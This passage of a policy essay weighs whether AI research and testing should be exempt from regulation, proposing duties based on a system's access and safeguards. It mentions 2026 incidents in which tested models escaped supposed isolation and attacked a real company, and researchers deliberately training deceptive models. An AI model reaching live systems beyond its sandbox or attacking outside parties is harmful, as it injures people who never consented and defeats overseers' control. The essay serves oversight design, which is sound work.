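Hugging Face's Clement Delangue wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would be far more informative than a summary, but they could contain stolen passwords or working attack methods, so companies would need to remove some material first.

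### Should research and testing be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that tests reveal dangers before the public encounters them. Evaluators may need a model's safety filters turned off, and a safety researcher may deliberately train a deceptive model to study how to detect deception. A law that treated these experiments like commercial products could prohibit the behavior they are meant to measure. Kwon and Casper accept that too narrow an exemption could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

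Paperwork would burden small research groups most, because they have no compliance department. An experimental model may also change several times a day, so a duty to report every change would produce many documents of little value. Competitors and spies would want detailed reports on unreleased models, which is a reason to limit what companies must send and who may read it.

The main argument against a broad exemption is that tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. That happened in the 2026 incidents, usually because the tests were less isolated than staff believed. An exemption based on an activity's purpose assumes that the activity stays contained.

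A broad exemption would also be easy to exploit. When a model writes code for its successor, a company can call the work research even though its business depends on the result. Kwon and Casper argue that competition rewards companies for moving quickly and accepting more security risk, which gives them a reason to label such work research.

Other industries regulate research before a product reaches the market. US drug companies must submit plans for clinical trials before the trials begin, and Stix and colleagues examine similar early controls on experimental aircraft, new chemicals and dangerous biological agents. Most AI experiments expose nobody outside the laboratory, so these comparisons don't justify rules for all AI research, but they are more persuasive for tests in which an agent could reach a live system.

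Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does instead of what its developer calls it. A duty might begin when a system does work the company relies on, can reach sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. The second condition would not have applied to Anthropic's tests, because staff believed the machines were offline. The third would have applied to OpenAI's and AISI's tests regardless of what anyone believed about their isolation.

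Regulators would still have to trust developers to report these facts. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check, but it would measure risk poorly because it doesn't account for a model's permissions.

A narrower exemption could protect research while keeping tests under oversight. Researchers would be exempt from limits on what a model may produce and from the documents required for a public release, but they would still have to list, isolate and monitor test systems and report break-ins. The trading regulation already works somewhat like this, since firms can let an algorithm fail in testing as long as the test is separate from production. CISA's directive likewise requires agencies to find their test servers without restricting the experiments on them.

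These duties would hardly have interfered with the measurements in the 2026 evaluations, but they could be excessive for a university group running a small model on invented data. The law could require such a group only to check, before each run, that the machine has no route to the internet. That check might have caught the error in Irregular's test environments before any of Anthropic's models attacked a real company.
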